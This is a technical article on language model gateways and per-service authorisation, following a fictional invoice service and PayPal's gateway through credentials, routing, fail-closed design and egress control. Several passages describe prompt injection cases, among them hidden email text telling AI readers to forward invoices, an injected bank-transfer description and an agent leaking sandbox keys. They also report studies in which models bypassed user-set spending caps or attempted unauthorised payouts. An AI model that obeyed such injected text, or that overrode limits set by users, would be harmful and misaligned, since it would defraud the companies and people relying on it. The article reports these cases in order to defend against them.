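# Gateways and per-service authorisation for software that calls language models

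## What happens when a service calls a language model, and what can go wrong

A language model gateway is a proxy between an organisation's programs, known as calling services, and the model providers, which are the companies or internal teams that run the models. The gateway identifies which service sent a request, checks what that service may use, forwards the request to a model and keeps a record of it. Some writers call it a router, relay or large language model (LLM) proxy. Per-service authorisation, which usually comes with a gateway, gives each service its own explicit grant of models, features and spending instead of one grant shared by the whole company.

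Services can send heavy traffic to language models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway at the payments company PayPal. By September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and carried roughly 200 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word) to more than 100 models.

Services that call a language model often pass it text from strangers, such as emails and web pages. A gateway handles some of the problems this can cause well but does little about the rest. Which problems it can handle depends on what a request contains and which parts of it the model reads.

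### What one request contains

Take an invoice service in a company's accounts department. It reads emails from suppliers and asks a model to summarise them for the staff. It also lets the model propose changes to the company's payment records, since suppliers do move offices and switch banks. The service is made up, though its troubles are not. To handle one email, it sends the provider a request with roughly these parts:

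| Part of the request | What the invoice service puts there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A secret string that the provider issued | The company |
| Model name | Which of the provider's models should answer | The service's developers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions: summarise supplier emails, keep it short, flag changes of address or bank | The service's developers |
| Tool definitions | The name, purpose and argument format of a function, `change_payment_record` | The service's developers |
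| User text | "What did our paper supplier send today?" | A clerk in accounts |
| Retrieved documents | The email, perhaps with earlier invoices from the same supplier | Anyone who can send the company an email |

In the sample requests that the AI company Anthropic publishes, the key is in a header, and the model name, tools and messages are in the body. The provider's servers use the key to decide whether to answer and whom to bill, and use the model name to pick a model. The model reads neither as part of its task.

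Everything else in the table reaches the model as text, including the parts that look like configuration. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the provider inserts tool definitions into the system message and bills them as input tokens. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement, in which the provider's software builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, some formatting instructions and any system prompt the customer wrote. So a tool definition works mostly as a description of a function and how the model can ask for it.

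The system prompt, the clerk's question and the supplier's email then reach the model as one continuous sequence of tokens. Providers tag each section with its role (system, user or tool) and train models to give some roles more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that wording often counts for more than the tag. Text that sounds like a user's request registers as one even when the tag marks it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model-driven program leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion about roles was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

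### What a tool call is

A model produces text and nothing else. To act on the world it needs a program that treats some of its text as a request to do something, and a tool call is text of that kind: structured output that asks the surrounding program to run a named function with given arguments. In Anthropic's format, the invoice service might receive this:

```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "name": "change_payment_record",
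  "input": {"supplier": "S-1042", "new_account": "20-00-00 41775532"}
}
```

OpenAI describes tool calling in five steps. The service sends the model a request that lists the available tools. The model returns a tool call. The service's own code runs the tool. The service then sends a second request containing the original prompt, the tool definitions, the tool call and its result. Finally, the model returns either a text answer or another tool call.

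The third step needs the most attention because the function runs inside the calling service, with whatever access that service has to databases and bank systems. A gateway between the service and the provider carries the proposal in the model's response and the result in the service's next request. The payment record changes between those two messages, and that change does not pass through the gateway.

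Providers offer some control over the form of a tool call. OpenAI's strict mode, for instance, makes the arguments follow the format the developer declared. This stops malformed account numbers, but not a correctly formatted one that belongs to a thief.

### An instruction in the email

Suppose an attacker has added an instruction below the invoice in one of the emails, asking whoever processes the email to change the supplier's bank account. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input to make the model follow their instructions.

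Criminals were altering bank details to commit fraud long before language models existed. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 in 2024 on an invoice sent from a supplier's genuine address. Criminals had got into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's accounts team read the invoice and judged it legitimate, though its bank later recovered most of the money. In the invoice service, a model reads each invoice first, and attackers have started to write instructions aimed at models. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The messages, addressed mostly to financial controllers, carried fake invoices for about $88,000 and an instruction in characters that mail programs do not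 display. The instruction told any AI reading the email to forward the message and its PDF to what looked like an accounts payable address. When Sublime tried the messages on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some identified the trick and recommended reporting it.

Injected text can also arrive through channels other than email, such as a bank transfer. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which they sent a customer of the digital bank Bunq €0.02 with an injected instruction in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a phishing message inside the bank's own app.

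Prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers tend to treat the two as the same kind of problem, which the article argues is dangerous. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Sublime Security, which sells protection against prompt injection, makes the same concession in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*.

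David C prefers an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The fraudster who wrote the email cannot change the company's payment records, but the invoice service can, because changing them is part of its job. The fraudster therefore doesn't need to steal a password or break into anything, and only has to get the service to make a change the company never wanted, under the service's own name and with its own valid permissions. In the database, that change looks like any other the invoice service makes.

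A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", which shifts the effort from preventing the confusion to limiting what a confused program can do. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. That seems the right assumption for anything that moves money, even though some models caught Sublime's hidden text, because a fraudster can send many emails and needs only one to work.

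### Four failures and four controls

The invoice service can fail without a malicious email, and the remedies differ enough that it helps to consider each kind of failure separately.

Someone could steal the provider's key. If a service keeps the key in a configuration file and a developer copies that file into a public code repository, anyone who finds it can send requests from anywhere, at the company's expense, until someone revokes the key. The company can prevent this by keeping the key (the provider credential) in the gateway and giving the service only an inbound credential, which proves the service's identity to the gateway but which the provider does not accept. A thief can still misuse a stolen inbound credential, but only through the gateway and only for what the company allows that service to do.

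A service might also use a model or a budget that nobody granted it, even by accident. A developer might switch the invoice service to the most expensive model for an afternoon's experiment and forget to switch it back, or a bug might make it summarise the same email ten thousand times. Per-service authorisation addresses this by having the gateway check every request against the models and budget granted to the service. The check has to run outside the model. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine of them bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the spending caps. Those caps limited spending of users' money rather than the bill for tokens, but a model would presumably also lift a token budget if it could.

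The malicious email passes both of these checks, because the invoice service's identity is genuine, it may use this model, and it is within budget. The harm comes when the service runs the tool call. Per-call authorisation addresses this by checking each call, including its argument values, before the function runs. The service might compare the proposed account number with a list of accounts that staff have confirmed by telephone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) studies nearly this situation, in which an attacker controls some of the text a model reads but none of the code, and wants to redirect a payout. The paper separates two decisions that developers often merge: which tools a model may see, and whether a given call may go ahead. A program that checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right format leaves the second decision to the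 model.

Models do attempt such calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a sandboxed test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for bulk email, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average. The average for fifteen flagship models was 19%, though some were much higher. A better model therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Separating instructions from untrusted text inside the calling service can also lower the risk, though not remove it, by making it harder for an email to produce the bad call.

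Finally, the company might be unable to trace a call afterwards. Suppose someone changes a supplier's account details, and the supplier complains in March that nobody has paid it since January. If forty services share one key, the provider's records show little more than that the company made a request. The software company Red Hat counts several identities in a single request, including the human user, the application, the tool and the model that produced the output, and warns against merging them into one shared credential. The control is a log that ties every request to the calling service and, where there is one, to the person behind it. The gateway can keep this log for model requests but cannot record the database change, so the invoice service also has to log its tool runs, with an identifier that links each run to the model output that prompted it. These logs are also worth reading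 before anyone complains because, according to David C, attackers usually need several tries, and a series of failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of them.

### When every service holds the key

The obvious way to use a model is direct integration, without a gateway. Each service holds the provider's key, uses the provider's format and tracks its own spending. Sasidharan and colleagues say this works for one team and one model, but they list four problems with it at PayPal's size.

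The first problem is credential sprawl, where long-lived keys spread through dozens of applications. There is no central place to restrict their permissions, replace them or revoke them, or to connect a call with the person who authorised it.

The next problem is format lock-in. According to the providers' guides, OpenAI expects the description of a tool's arguments in a field named `parameters`, while Anthropic expects it in one named `input_schema`. The tool calls that come back also differ. Formats can change within one company too, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which accepts tools only through a newer interface than the one many existing programs use. These differences aren't hard to program around, but each service has to do it separately, and a team that wants to switch models during an outage has to change its code first.

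Another problem is ungoverned spending. Costs build up separately for each key and vendor, so nobody sees a department's total until the invoices arrive, and its managers cannot cap it. The last problem is uneven governance. Each integration handles authentication, logging, limits and data protection in its own way, so the security and finance teams have no single place to look.

These complaints come from engineers who went on to build a gateway, and a company with three services may not be much troubled by any of them. They do match three of the invoice service's failures: the stolen key, the unapproved spending and the untraceable call. They do not include prompt injection, which direct integration does not cause. Routing the same request through a gateway still sends the email's text to the same model.

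### Two meanings of "separating control from data"

Writers on gateways and writers on prompt injection both recommend separating control from data, and they mean unrelated things by it.

Gateway engineers take the phrase "control plane" from networking. The control plane is the part of a system where administrators set configuration and policy, and the data plane is the part that carries the traffic. PayPal's control plane holds the list of models, their prices and the rules about who may use them, and its data plane applies those rules to each request. For example, an administrator sets the invoice service's monthly budget in the control plane, and the service's request for a summary goes through the data plane.

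In writing on prompt injection, control flow means which steps a program runs and in what order, and data flow means which values pass between those steps. An attacker can target either. If the clerk asked only for a summary and the email gets the model to call `change_payment_record`, the attacker has changed the control flow. If the supplier really is switching banks and the clerk asked the service to update the record, the attacker can target the data flow by getting a different account number into the call. Fixing the order of the steps in advance would not stop this second attack, because every step still runs as planned.

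The two separations are independent. Even if a company prevents traffic from changing its gateway's policies, the text of an email can still determine which function the invoice service runs next.

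## How a gateway handles one request

PayPal's engineers have published a detailed account of their gateway, so this section follows a request through it. They built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy that many companies use to pass web traffic between programs. Envoy manages the connections, and PayPal added features specific to language models, such as checks on who may call which model and translation between the providers' formats. Suppose the invoice service uses this gateway and has to summarise an email.

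### From the service to the provider

The service sends a web request. The path shows which provider's format the service uses, the headers carry its inbound credential, and the body holds the rest of the request. Envoy first passes the headers to a separate program that Sasidharan and colleagues call the control service, which notes the format and the credential. Envoy then collects the whole body, up to a size limit, before anything else happens.

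This gateway has to wait for the whole request body before it chooses a destination, because the body contains the model's name. The name determines which provider should get the request, which credential it needs, what it will cost and whether this caller may send it. Agent Router, an open-source gateway called Envoy AI Gateway until September 2026, also takes the model's name from the body, according to Envoy AI Gateway's *Data Plane and Traffic Flow*. An ordinary proxy, by contrast, can often choose a destination from the path and headers and start forwarding before the body has fully arrived.

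Once the body is there, PayPal's control service does the following, in this order:

1. It authenticates the caller.
2. It finds the model's name in the body and looks it up in a registry, which lists every model the gateway supports, where each one runs and what it costs.
3. It checks whether this caller may use this model.
4. It obtains the provider credential.
5. It checks rate limits and spending.
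6. It rewrites the path into the one the provider expects, and has Envoy discard the route it had picked from the original path and pick again.

A caller who fails the access check never causes the gateway to obtain a credential. A caller who is over budget does, but the credential stays inside the gateway, so this seems harmless. (The budgets that PayPal describes apply to people. It governs services like this one through their registrations.)

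A filter inside Envoy then translates the request into the provider's format. PayPal converts each format to and from one common representation, so five formats need five pieces of code. Converting directly between every pair of N formats would take N(N−1) converters, or twenty for five formats. If the service and the provider use the same format, the gateway normally forwards the bytes unchanged. If only the wrapping around the messages differs, the gateway rewrites only the wrapping.

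Translation can cause failures that are hard to foresee. Google's Gemini models, for example, attach a signature to each tool call and require it back on the next turn, but some client programs drop fields they don't recognise. PayPal's filter hides the signature inside the tool call's identifier, which clients have to send back anyway, and extracts it when the next request arrives. Without this, a service that switched to Gemini could fail on its second request, after its first tool call had worked.

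### The answer comes back in pieces

Providers usually stream an answer, sending it in small chunks as the model produces it. The filter converts each chunk into the service's format and forwards it, holding back only a piece that is still incomplete. It also reads the provider's count of tokens used and sends it in trailers, which are like headers but follow the body. The control service reads the trailers, calculates the price and records the spending. If the provider rejected the credential, the control service also deletes its cached copy.

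Sasidharan and colleagues split the work between two programs. They put a task in the control service if it needs information from elsewhere, such as the company directory, the spending counters or the store of secrets, and inside Envoy if it needs only the bytes passing through. The control service is written in Go and can scale independently of Envoy. The translation filter is written in Rust and compiled to WebAssembly, a format for running sandboxed code inside another program.

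A single answer can have thousands of chunks, and a translator outside the proxy would have to exchange a message with it for each one. PayPal's control service normally takes part three times, for the request headers, the request body and the response trailers, however long the answer is. A second outside program collects metrics from a copy of the stream, but Envoy does not wait for it. The main exception is a data-loss filter that has to change the response, which makes the response wait.

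It is less clear how much time this saves than how many messages. Models leave gaps between chunks, so a short pause on each chunk would not add up to a long delay unless the outside program fell behind. Sasidharan and colleagues say they wanted to avoid a network round trip for every chunk, and contrast their design with Agent Router's, which translates in an outside program. But Envoy AI Gateway's *Control Plane Explained* describes that program as running beside the proxy and communicating with it through a local socket rather than the network. The overhead PayPal avoided is therefore probably smaller than its comparison implies, but there is some, since Agent Router's documentation mentions moving the code into the proxy as a possible way to improve performance.

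If one provider fails and the gateway retries with another, it has to translate the original request again, because the second provider needs a different format and credential. Agent Router does this work at a stage that Envoy repeats on each attempt. PayPal's gateway is more cautious about retrying, because many automatic retries would add to the load on a provider that already has problems. It tries only one other endpoint, and only if the connection failed or the provider reported that it was unavailable.

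### When a part breaks

For each component, PayPal's engineers decided in advance what should happen to a request if that component broke. A component fails closed if the gateway then refuses the request, and fails open if the gateway lets it through.

| What goes wrong | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The control service is down | Refuses the request |
| It cannot evaluate an access rule | Refuses the request |
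| It cannot evaluate a spending rule | Refuses the request, or only logs the error if the rule is on trial |
| A data-protection check cannot finish | Does not send the request to the provider |
| The configuration is invalid at startup | Does not start |
| A new version of the policy fails to load | Keeps using the last version that worked |
| The metrics service is down | Handles requests as usual |
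| The caller disconnects during the answer | Still writes a usage record |

The reasoning is that an access rule gives no protection if it lapses during an outage, because an attacker could wait for an outage or cause one. Losing some metrics does much less damage than stopping all traffic.

Envoy lets an administrator make this choice. According to Envoy's *External processing service (proto)*, the proxy returns an error to the caller when the outside program fails, unless an administrator has configured it to ignore errors. But if the outside program ends the exchange without an error, Envoy carries on without it, according to the same documentation. A bug that made a control service finish early could therefore make it skip its own checks. In a gateway like PayPal's, the request would then presumably reach the provider without a usable credential and fail there, which is one more reason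 to keep keys out of the services.

Because the gateway fails closed, nobody can use any model through it while the control service is down. PayPal tries to make this rare. When it updates the control service, it starts a full set of new copies before stopping any old ones, and lets the old ones finish their work.

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway written in Python, lets users choose the opposite. It keeps callers' keys in a database, and *Production Best Practices* describes an option that lets requests through when the gateway cannot reach that database. These requests run under a restricted fallback identity, never an administrator's, and the documentation warns against using the option on a gateway exposed to the public internet. If the gateway reaches the database but the lookup fails, it still refuses the request. The option keeps services running, but it suspends per-service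 authorisation during the outage, at least for callers whose keys the gateway has not recently cached.

A failure rule can also be wrong in practice. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes outages that several of its users had around April 2026. Their databases briefly became unresponsive, and the gateway should have recovered by reconnecting. But it first waited for the old database client to shut down, which froze the entire program, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes, the system running the gateway, got no reply to its health checks and killed the gateway. The health check had been deliberately designed not to use the database, but it ran in the same program, so it froze too. LiteLLM's engineers reproduced the fault by pausing a test database, which is an easy test to run on any gateway before relying on a table like PayPal's.

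### Changing the rules while traffic flows

A mistake in a new rule can cut off thousands of people at once, so PayPal first runs new rules in shadow mode. The gateway evaluates each rule against real requests and records the results, but blocks nothing. Administrators can see who is close to or over a limit, and switch on enforcement when they are satisfied.

This matters more at PayPal than it might elsewhere because PayPal's budgets count spending from before they were set. If an administrator adds a monthly cap on the 20th, it counts everything spent since the 1st, and anyone already over the cap loses access immediately. The drawback of shadow mode is that a program with a runaway bug can keep spending while the rule is being tested.

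PayPal also kept the decisions separate from the rest of the system. The control service gathers facts, such as who is calling and how much they have spent, and passes them to Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for evaluating rules. The engine returns a decision and changes nothing, so engineers can test a rule or preview its effects without affecting live traffic. When PayPal replaced an older engine with this one, it ran the two side by side and checked that they reached the same decisions.

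A policy change has to reach every running copy of the gateway. When an administrator saves a change, it goes into a database. The copies elect a single process, so that two never compete, to pack the current rules, the list of models and a snapshot of the organisation chart into a numbered bundle. Each copy checks regularly for a new bundle and loads it without restarting. The saved version and the version being enforced can differ for a while, so the management interface shows both.

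LiteLLM works in a similar way, with each copy checking the database every 30 seconds by default. That delay hardly matters when the change adds a model, but it matters more when someone has taken over the invoice service and the company wants to withdraw its access. The rule about keeping the last policy that worked can also delay a withdrawal, because the old grant stays in force if the update that revokes it fails to load. Administrators who revoke something urgently should check the enforced version, not the saved one.

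Copies of a gateway also need to share their usage counts. Without a shared store, each copy of LiteLLM enforces rate limits by itself, so ten copies could let through 1,000 requests a minute when the limit is 100.

PayPal also introduced the gateway itself gradually, because hundreds of applications already depended on an older one and it could not ask every team to rewrite its integration. The engineers first put Envoy in front of the old service without changing anything else. They then moved authentication, credentials, translation and policy into the new system one at a time.

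### What the extra step costs

Sasidharan and colleagues measured how much time the gateway adds to a request. They used a synthetic provider, which always took 110 milliseconds to respond, instead of a real one. They ran two and then four instances of the gateway, each with four virtual processors, and simulated 1,000 and 2,000 users for five minutes per run, which produced about 1,100 and 2,260 requests a second. In all four runs, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds. The 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, was 10 or 11 milliseconds, and no request failed.

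The figures barely changed when the load doubled or when the engineers added instances. This suggests that the extra time goes to processing each request, not queueing, and that the test never came near the gateway's limit. The test therefore doesn't show how the gateway behaves when overloaded.

The test was also easier than real traffic. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from its cache, and the load generator ran in the same cluster as the gateway. The test covered authentication, model lookup, credentials and rewriting, but in production the overhead also depends on which policies apply. The most important gap is that timing stopped when the provider's response began, so the benchmark did not measure the translation of streamed answers, which PayPal moved into the proxy to make it fast.

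In *What Is an AI Gateway (LLM Gateway)?*, Aleinikov (2026) tested four proxies against the same imitation model, giving each proxy two processors. The general-purpose proxies nginx and Kong and the AI gateway Portkey each added less than 2 milliseconds to an ordinary reply, and LiteLLM added about 4. But Portkey also added a constant 28 milliseconds before the first piece of a streamed answer, a delay that PayPal's method would not have caught.

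The delay a gateway adds is small compared with the time a model takes to answer. Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Latency* reports a test by Broadcom in which Agent Router's software added about 2 milliseconds, or 0.01% of the total, which implies answers that took around 20 seconds. Tetrate sells a product built on that software, but its figure is close to the others. Gateways differ much more in capacity. In Aleinikov's test, LiteLLM with two worker processes handled about 400 ordinary requests a second, or 100 streamed ones, while the other three passed 2,000 without an error. LiteLLM has since reported that a Rust version of its gateway handles 6,782 requests a second, compared with 453 for the Python version.

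PayPal's production figures cover some of what its benchmark leaves out. As of September 2026, the gateway handled millions of requests a day from PayPal's developers and hundreds of production uses. The busiest single workload peaked at 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second, less than half the highest rate in the benchmark. The gateway has also carried more than 2,000 simultaneous voice calls of up to 30 minutes each. A model request that fails during an update can be retried, but a dropped call cuts off a customer, so an old copy of the proxy keeps running for up to an hour while its calls finish. PayPal updated the gateway more than ten times during live calls without dropping any. It reports 99.999% availability by its own indicator. If that indicator measured plain uptime, 99.999% would allow about five minutes of downtime a year.

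The gateway can also save money. Programs that write code resend the same long instructions with every request, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. PayPal's gateway marks the parts worth caching, without any change to the programs, and up to 96% of the input came from the cache.

### Where the gateway can run

PayPal's system has about 52,000 lines of code, not counting tests. Most companies won't write that much, and they don't have to, because they can install or rent an existing gateway. But they still need to decide where the checks should run.

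| Placement | Where the checks run | What changes in the service | The simplest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Inside the service | Its code calls the library | Call the provider without the library |
| Sidecar | In a separate program beside each service | Often only network settings and a trusted certificate | Ignore the network settings |
| Central gateway | On servers the company runs | An address and a credential | Call the provider's own address |
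| Managed gateway | On another company's servers | An address and a credential | Call the provider's own address |

A library is the easiest to start with and adds no network hop. It can translate formats, retry failed requests and count tokens. It is a weak control on the service, because it runs with the service's permissions and needs the provider's key in the service's memory. Anyone who takes over the invoice service gets the key and can skip the checks. Each team also has to update its own copy.

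A sidecar is a separate program that runs next to the service, usually on the same machine. It can hold the key itself. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes one for Hermes, an AI agent that runs commands inside a sandbox. The sandbox used to contain the real keys, and an injected instruction could get the agent to print them and send them away. Now the sandbox contains only substitute tokens, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, replaces them with the real keys.

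To read or change encrypted requests, such a proxy has to present its own certificate to the service, and the service has to trust it. In its setup guide, the security company Akto gives different steps for setting up this trust in Node.js, Java and other languages. It warns that with some settings, supplying only the proxy's certificate breaks every call the proxy does not intercept.

A central gateway keeps the rules, keys and logs in one place, but it adds another system that everything depends on. Agent Router, an open-source gateway, began in 2024 with engineers at Bloomberg who needed one interface to several providers, failover between them and limits on tokens. Hughberg and Barrera (2026), in *Agent Router*, say that a program can start using it by changing one variable, the address it sends requests to, and that the same configuration works on a laptop, a dedicated server or a cluster.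 Another open-source gateway, agentgateway, carries ordinary web traffic as well as requests to models and tools, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026). Sasidharan and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf proxy before building their own. They found that it routed well, but at the time it lacked the support PayPal needed for voice calls, enforceable budgets and rules tied to the organisation chart. A small company is unlikely to need any of these.

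Another company operates a managed gateway on the customer's behalf. Cloudflare and Microsoft's Azure offer managed gateways, and Tetrate sells a hosted version of Agent Router that works with either the customer's provider keys or Tetrate's. The customer has to trust the operator with its prompts, and often with its keys. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that a client cannot tell from outside whether a gateway follows its documented policies, so the customer has little way to check on the operator.

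Aleinikov thinks a single application with a single provider can do without a gateway, which seems right as long as someone monitors spending.

### Closing the ways round

Services can bypass the gateway in all four placements, which makes it closer to a convenience than a control. Security engineers use the term complete mediation when every use of some authority has to pass through a check. Here the authority is the ability to get an answer from a model. To get an answer without the gateway, the invoice service needs a key that the provider accepts and a network path to the provider, and the company has to take away both.

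If the company takes away only the key, a developer in a hurry can still paste in a personal one, and the service will work again, but its calls will bypass every budget and log. An attacker who has taken over the service can also bring a key and send the supplier records to a model through an account the company doesn't know about.

If the company instead blocks the network path but leaves the key in the service's configuration, the service can no longer call the provider. However, a thief who copies the key can still call the provider from a machine outside the company's network.

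Companies that run many services often manage the connections between them with software called a service mesh, which can send outgoing traffic through a gateway automatically. In the setup that agentgateway's *Ambient Egress* describes, the service calls the external address as usual and the mesh, Istio, reroutes the call. The service's code need not refer to the gateway, but rerouting doesn't block traffic that bypasses the mesh. Istio's *Egress Gateways* warns that Istio cannot securely enforce use of the gateway by itself, because an attacker who gets past the mesh's local proxy can reach external services directly. Ambient Mesh's *Controlling mesh egress* gives the same warning about the newer kind of mesh used in agentgateway's guide, where a service can opt out.

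Something outside the mesh has to do the blocking, such as a firewall or a Kubernetes network policy, which lists the destinations that a group of programs may reach. agentgateway's guide includes such a policy as an optional step, but a company that wants complete mediation needs it. The policy lets the services reach only the system that looks up internet addresses, the mesh's own components and the gateway. The blogger inerciatech (2026) describes a similar arrangement for LiteLLM, in which only the gateway's own programs may connect to the providers. Kubernetes relies on a networking plugin to enforce these policies, so the same policy can behave differently on two clusters.

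A list of permitted hostnames can also leave a gap. agentgateway's *Egress proxy* describes a mode in which the proxy reads the destination's hostname and forwards the traffic without decrypting it, so it cannot identify which key or model a request uses. If the list includes the provider's hostname, perhaps because one old application still needs it, any service behind the proxy can call the provider with any key. To close the gap, the company can remove that hostname from the list or have the proxy decrypt and inspect the traffic.

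Models inside the company need the same protection. PayPal runs some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. A rule that blocks only the public internet would not stop a service from calling servers like these directly. Sasidharan and colleagues write that "governed" AI traffic now flows through one entry point, which does not mean that all AI traffic does. A company can check whether its services can bypass the gateway by logging in to one of them, calling each provider and internal model server directly with a valid key, and seeing whether any respond.

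## Identifying the calling service and deciding what it may use

A gateway must identify the service that sent a request before it can apply a grant. A service can prove its identity in several ways, which differ mainly in what a thief could do with a stolen credential and for how long. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Inbound credential | What the service shows the gateway | What a thief gains | For how long |
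|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | The same secret that every other service uses | Everything those services may do | Until the company replaces the key in all of them |
| Virtual key | A secret of its own | What that service may do | Until someone blocks the key, or it expires |
| Signed short-lived token | A signed statement of its name, the recipient and an expiry time | What that service may do at that recipient | Usually minutes |
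| Workload identity with mutual TLS | A certificate, and proof that it holds the matching private key | Nothing from the certificate alone; with the private key, what that service may do | Usually up to an hour or so |

### Keys

With a shared key, the gateway cannot identify which of the company's services is calling. Mozilla.ai's guide *Authentication* suggests a single master key for internal services in trusted environments, but the caller then has to state whose usage it is, and it can give a false answer. In LiteLLM, the master key is also the administrator's key, so a thief could use it to create more keys, which would presumably keep working after the company changed the master key.

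A virtual key is a key that the gateway issues to one service and that the provider never sees. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes how an administrator can give each key its own list of allowed models, budget, rate limits and expiry date, and can block one key without affecting the others. These controls are enough for per-service authorisation, and most companies should probably start with them.

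The same documentation reveals two easy mistakes. The first is to set up a service, such as the invoice service, under an administrator's account. Its key can then create and change other keys unless someone restricts which functions it may call, which could give the service far more power than its list of models suggests. The second is to require an expiry date only when someone creates a key. That check does not run when someone edits the key, so a user can create one with an expiry date and then remove the date. LiteLLM now has a single check that covers creating, editing and regenerating keys, and its sample policy limits every key to seven days.

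Virtual keys are bearer credentials, as agentgateway's *Virtual keys* points out, which means that the gateway accepts them from anyone who presents them.

### Tokens and workload identities

A signed token is also a bearer credential, but a much shorter-lived one. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, defines one type in its *JWT-SVID* specification. Each token must contain the calling service's name, at least one intended recipient and an expiry time, and the issuer signs all of it. A service that receives a token must reject it unless the token lists that service as an intended recipient.

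The standard strongly recommends naming only one recipient. If a token lists both the gateway and the payments database, whoever controls the gateway can send the token to the database and pass as the invoice service. Even with one recipient, anyone who intercepts the token has all its privileges until it expires. With SPIRE, the software that usually issues these identities, tokens expire after five minutes by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

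If the service gets its tokens by presenting a permanent password, a thief will steal the password instead of the tokens. With a workload identity, the platform that runs the service confirms the service's identity, so the service doesn't need a permanent password.

With SPIRE, an administrator first registers the invoice service and describes how to recognise it, for example by the Kubernetes account it runs under. The machine proves its own identity to the SPIRE server with, for example, a document signed by Amazon's cloud or a token from Kubernetes. SPIRE's agent on that machine then checks the running program against the description and gives it a certificate with a private key, so no developer has to put a secret in the service's configuration.

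The service uses the certificate for mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each end shows a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes, but the certificates are harder to misuse because the private key never crosses the network. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* notes that the certificate need not be secret.

Mutual TLS identifies the programs at each end of a connection, which may not include the service that made the request. If a load balancer sits between the invoice service and the gateway and opens its own connection, the gateway receives the load balancer's certificate. The WIT-SVID, a newer kind of token, avoids this problem by including the service's public key. The service has to prove with each request that it holds the matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. The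 SPIFFE project expects few programming languages to support WIT-SVIDs at first.

A company that doesn't want to run SPIRE can use service accounts. Kubernetes, Azure and Google Cloud can each attach an account to a program and supply it with short-lived signed tokens, which the gateway can verify. Downloading a permanent key for the account defeats the purpose, because that key is another secret that could be stolen.

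None of these methods helps much against an attacker who controls the running service, because such an attacker can obtain fresh credentials for as long as the service can. The quickest response is to withdraw the service's grant at the gateway rather than wait for its certificate to expire.

### Requests made for a person

The invoice service summarises the night's emails on its own, but it also answers requests from clerks. When a clerk makes a request, the gateway may need to check the clerk's rights and budget as well as the service's.

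Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways for a service to act for a person. In impersonation, the service gets a token that makes it indistinguishable from the clerk. In delegation, the token names both of them. Their standard puts the person in a field called `sub`, for subject, and the service in a field called `act`, for actor. For the invoice service, the contents might look like this:

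```
{
  "aud": "https://llm-gateway.example.com",
  "exp": 1796461500,
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "invoice-service"},
  "platform": "accounts-portal",
  "tags": {"workflow": "daily-summary"}
}
```

The last two fields are not part of the standard but follow PayPal's practice of also recording the platform, here the internal website where the clerk signed in. Because the three names are in separate fields, the gateway can apply the clerk's budget, check the service's grant and show the platform's owner how much traffic the platform produces.

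If several services pass a request along, the standard allows one `act` field to be nested inside another to record the earlier services. It requires recipients to base access decisions only on the person and the current actor, not on those earlier entries.

Implementations sometimes differ on whether the user or the agent is the token's subject. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user, Alice, asks a summarising agent to read a document. The token lists the agent as the subject and Alice as the actor. A gateway that followed the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent, and might charge the agent's budget instead of hers. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards provide the parts but no consistent way to combine them. Until companies adopt a common format,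 anyone connecting two systems should compare a real token from each.

In Red Hat's demonstration, the certificate identifies the calling service, the token shows whom that service is acting for, and the agent gets only the rights that both Alice and the agent have. Red Hat argues that a compromised service cannot forge a token and that a thief with only a token cannot get past mutual TLS. That seems right, but if the gateway checks the two separately, another compromised service could present a stolen token with its own valid certificate. The gateway can prevent this by checking that the certificate and the token's `act` field name the same service.

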